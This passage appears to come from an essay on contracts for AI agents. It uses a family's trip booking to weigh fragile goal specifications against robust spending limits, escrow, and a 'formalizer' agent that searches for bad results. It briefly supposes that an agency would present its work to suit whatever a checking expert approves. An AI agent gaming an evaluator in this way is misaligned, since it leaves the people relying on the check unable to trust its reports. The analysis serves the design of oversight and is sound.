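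The proposed remedy in PC2 is a "formalizer", an AI agent that drafts the clauses, explains them in ordinary language, and searches for results that satisfy them but look wrong. It might show the family the trip to Lisbon, Oslo and Athens and ask whether they would accept it. This could help a lot, because people find it much easier to reject a bad example than to notice a missing formula. But the formalizer is also a model and may miss the example that matters, and nobody has tested how well it works. Reviewed templates for common deals would also help, since each family could benefit from earlier families' mistakes.

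The objection is much stronger against the goal than against the limits. To write a good goal, the family has to describe a successful trip, and anything it leaves out can spoil the result. The 2,000-euro limit works even if no one foresees how the money might be wasted. In the worst case, the family loses 2,300 euros and gets three well-rated rooms in the wrong places, but its savings are safe and no stranger has its passport. The lender's daily allowance protects him in the same way, even if his agent's reasons for lending are terrible. Limits can also leave something out. A contract that protected the passport but didn't mention the family's home address would let the agent give the address to anyone.

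The family could close the gap by adding a final question for the expert, such as whether the bookings make a sensible trip. The agency would then have reason to present the trip in whatever way the expert tends to approve. Or the family could require its own approval before the escrow pays out. That would deal with Lisbon, Oslo and Athens, but it would also let the family refuse to pay for a good trip unless the agency accepted a lower price, which is the hold-up that automatic payment was meant to prevent.
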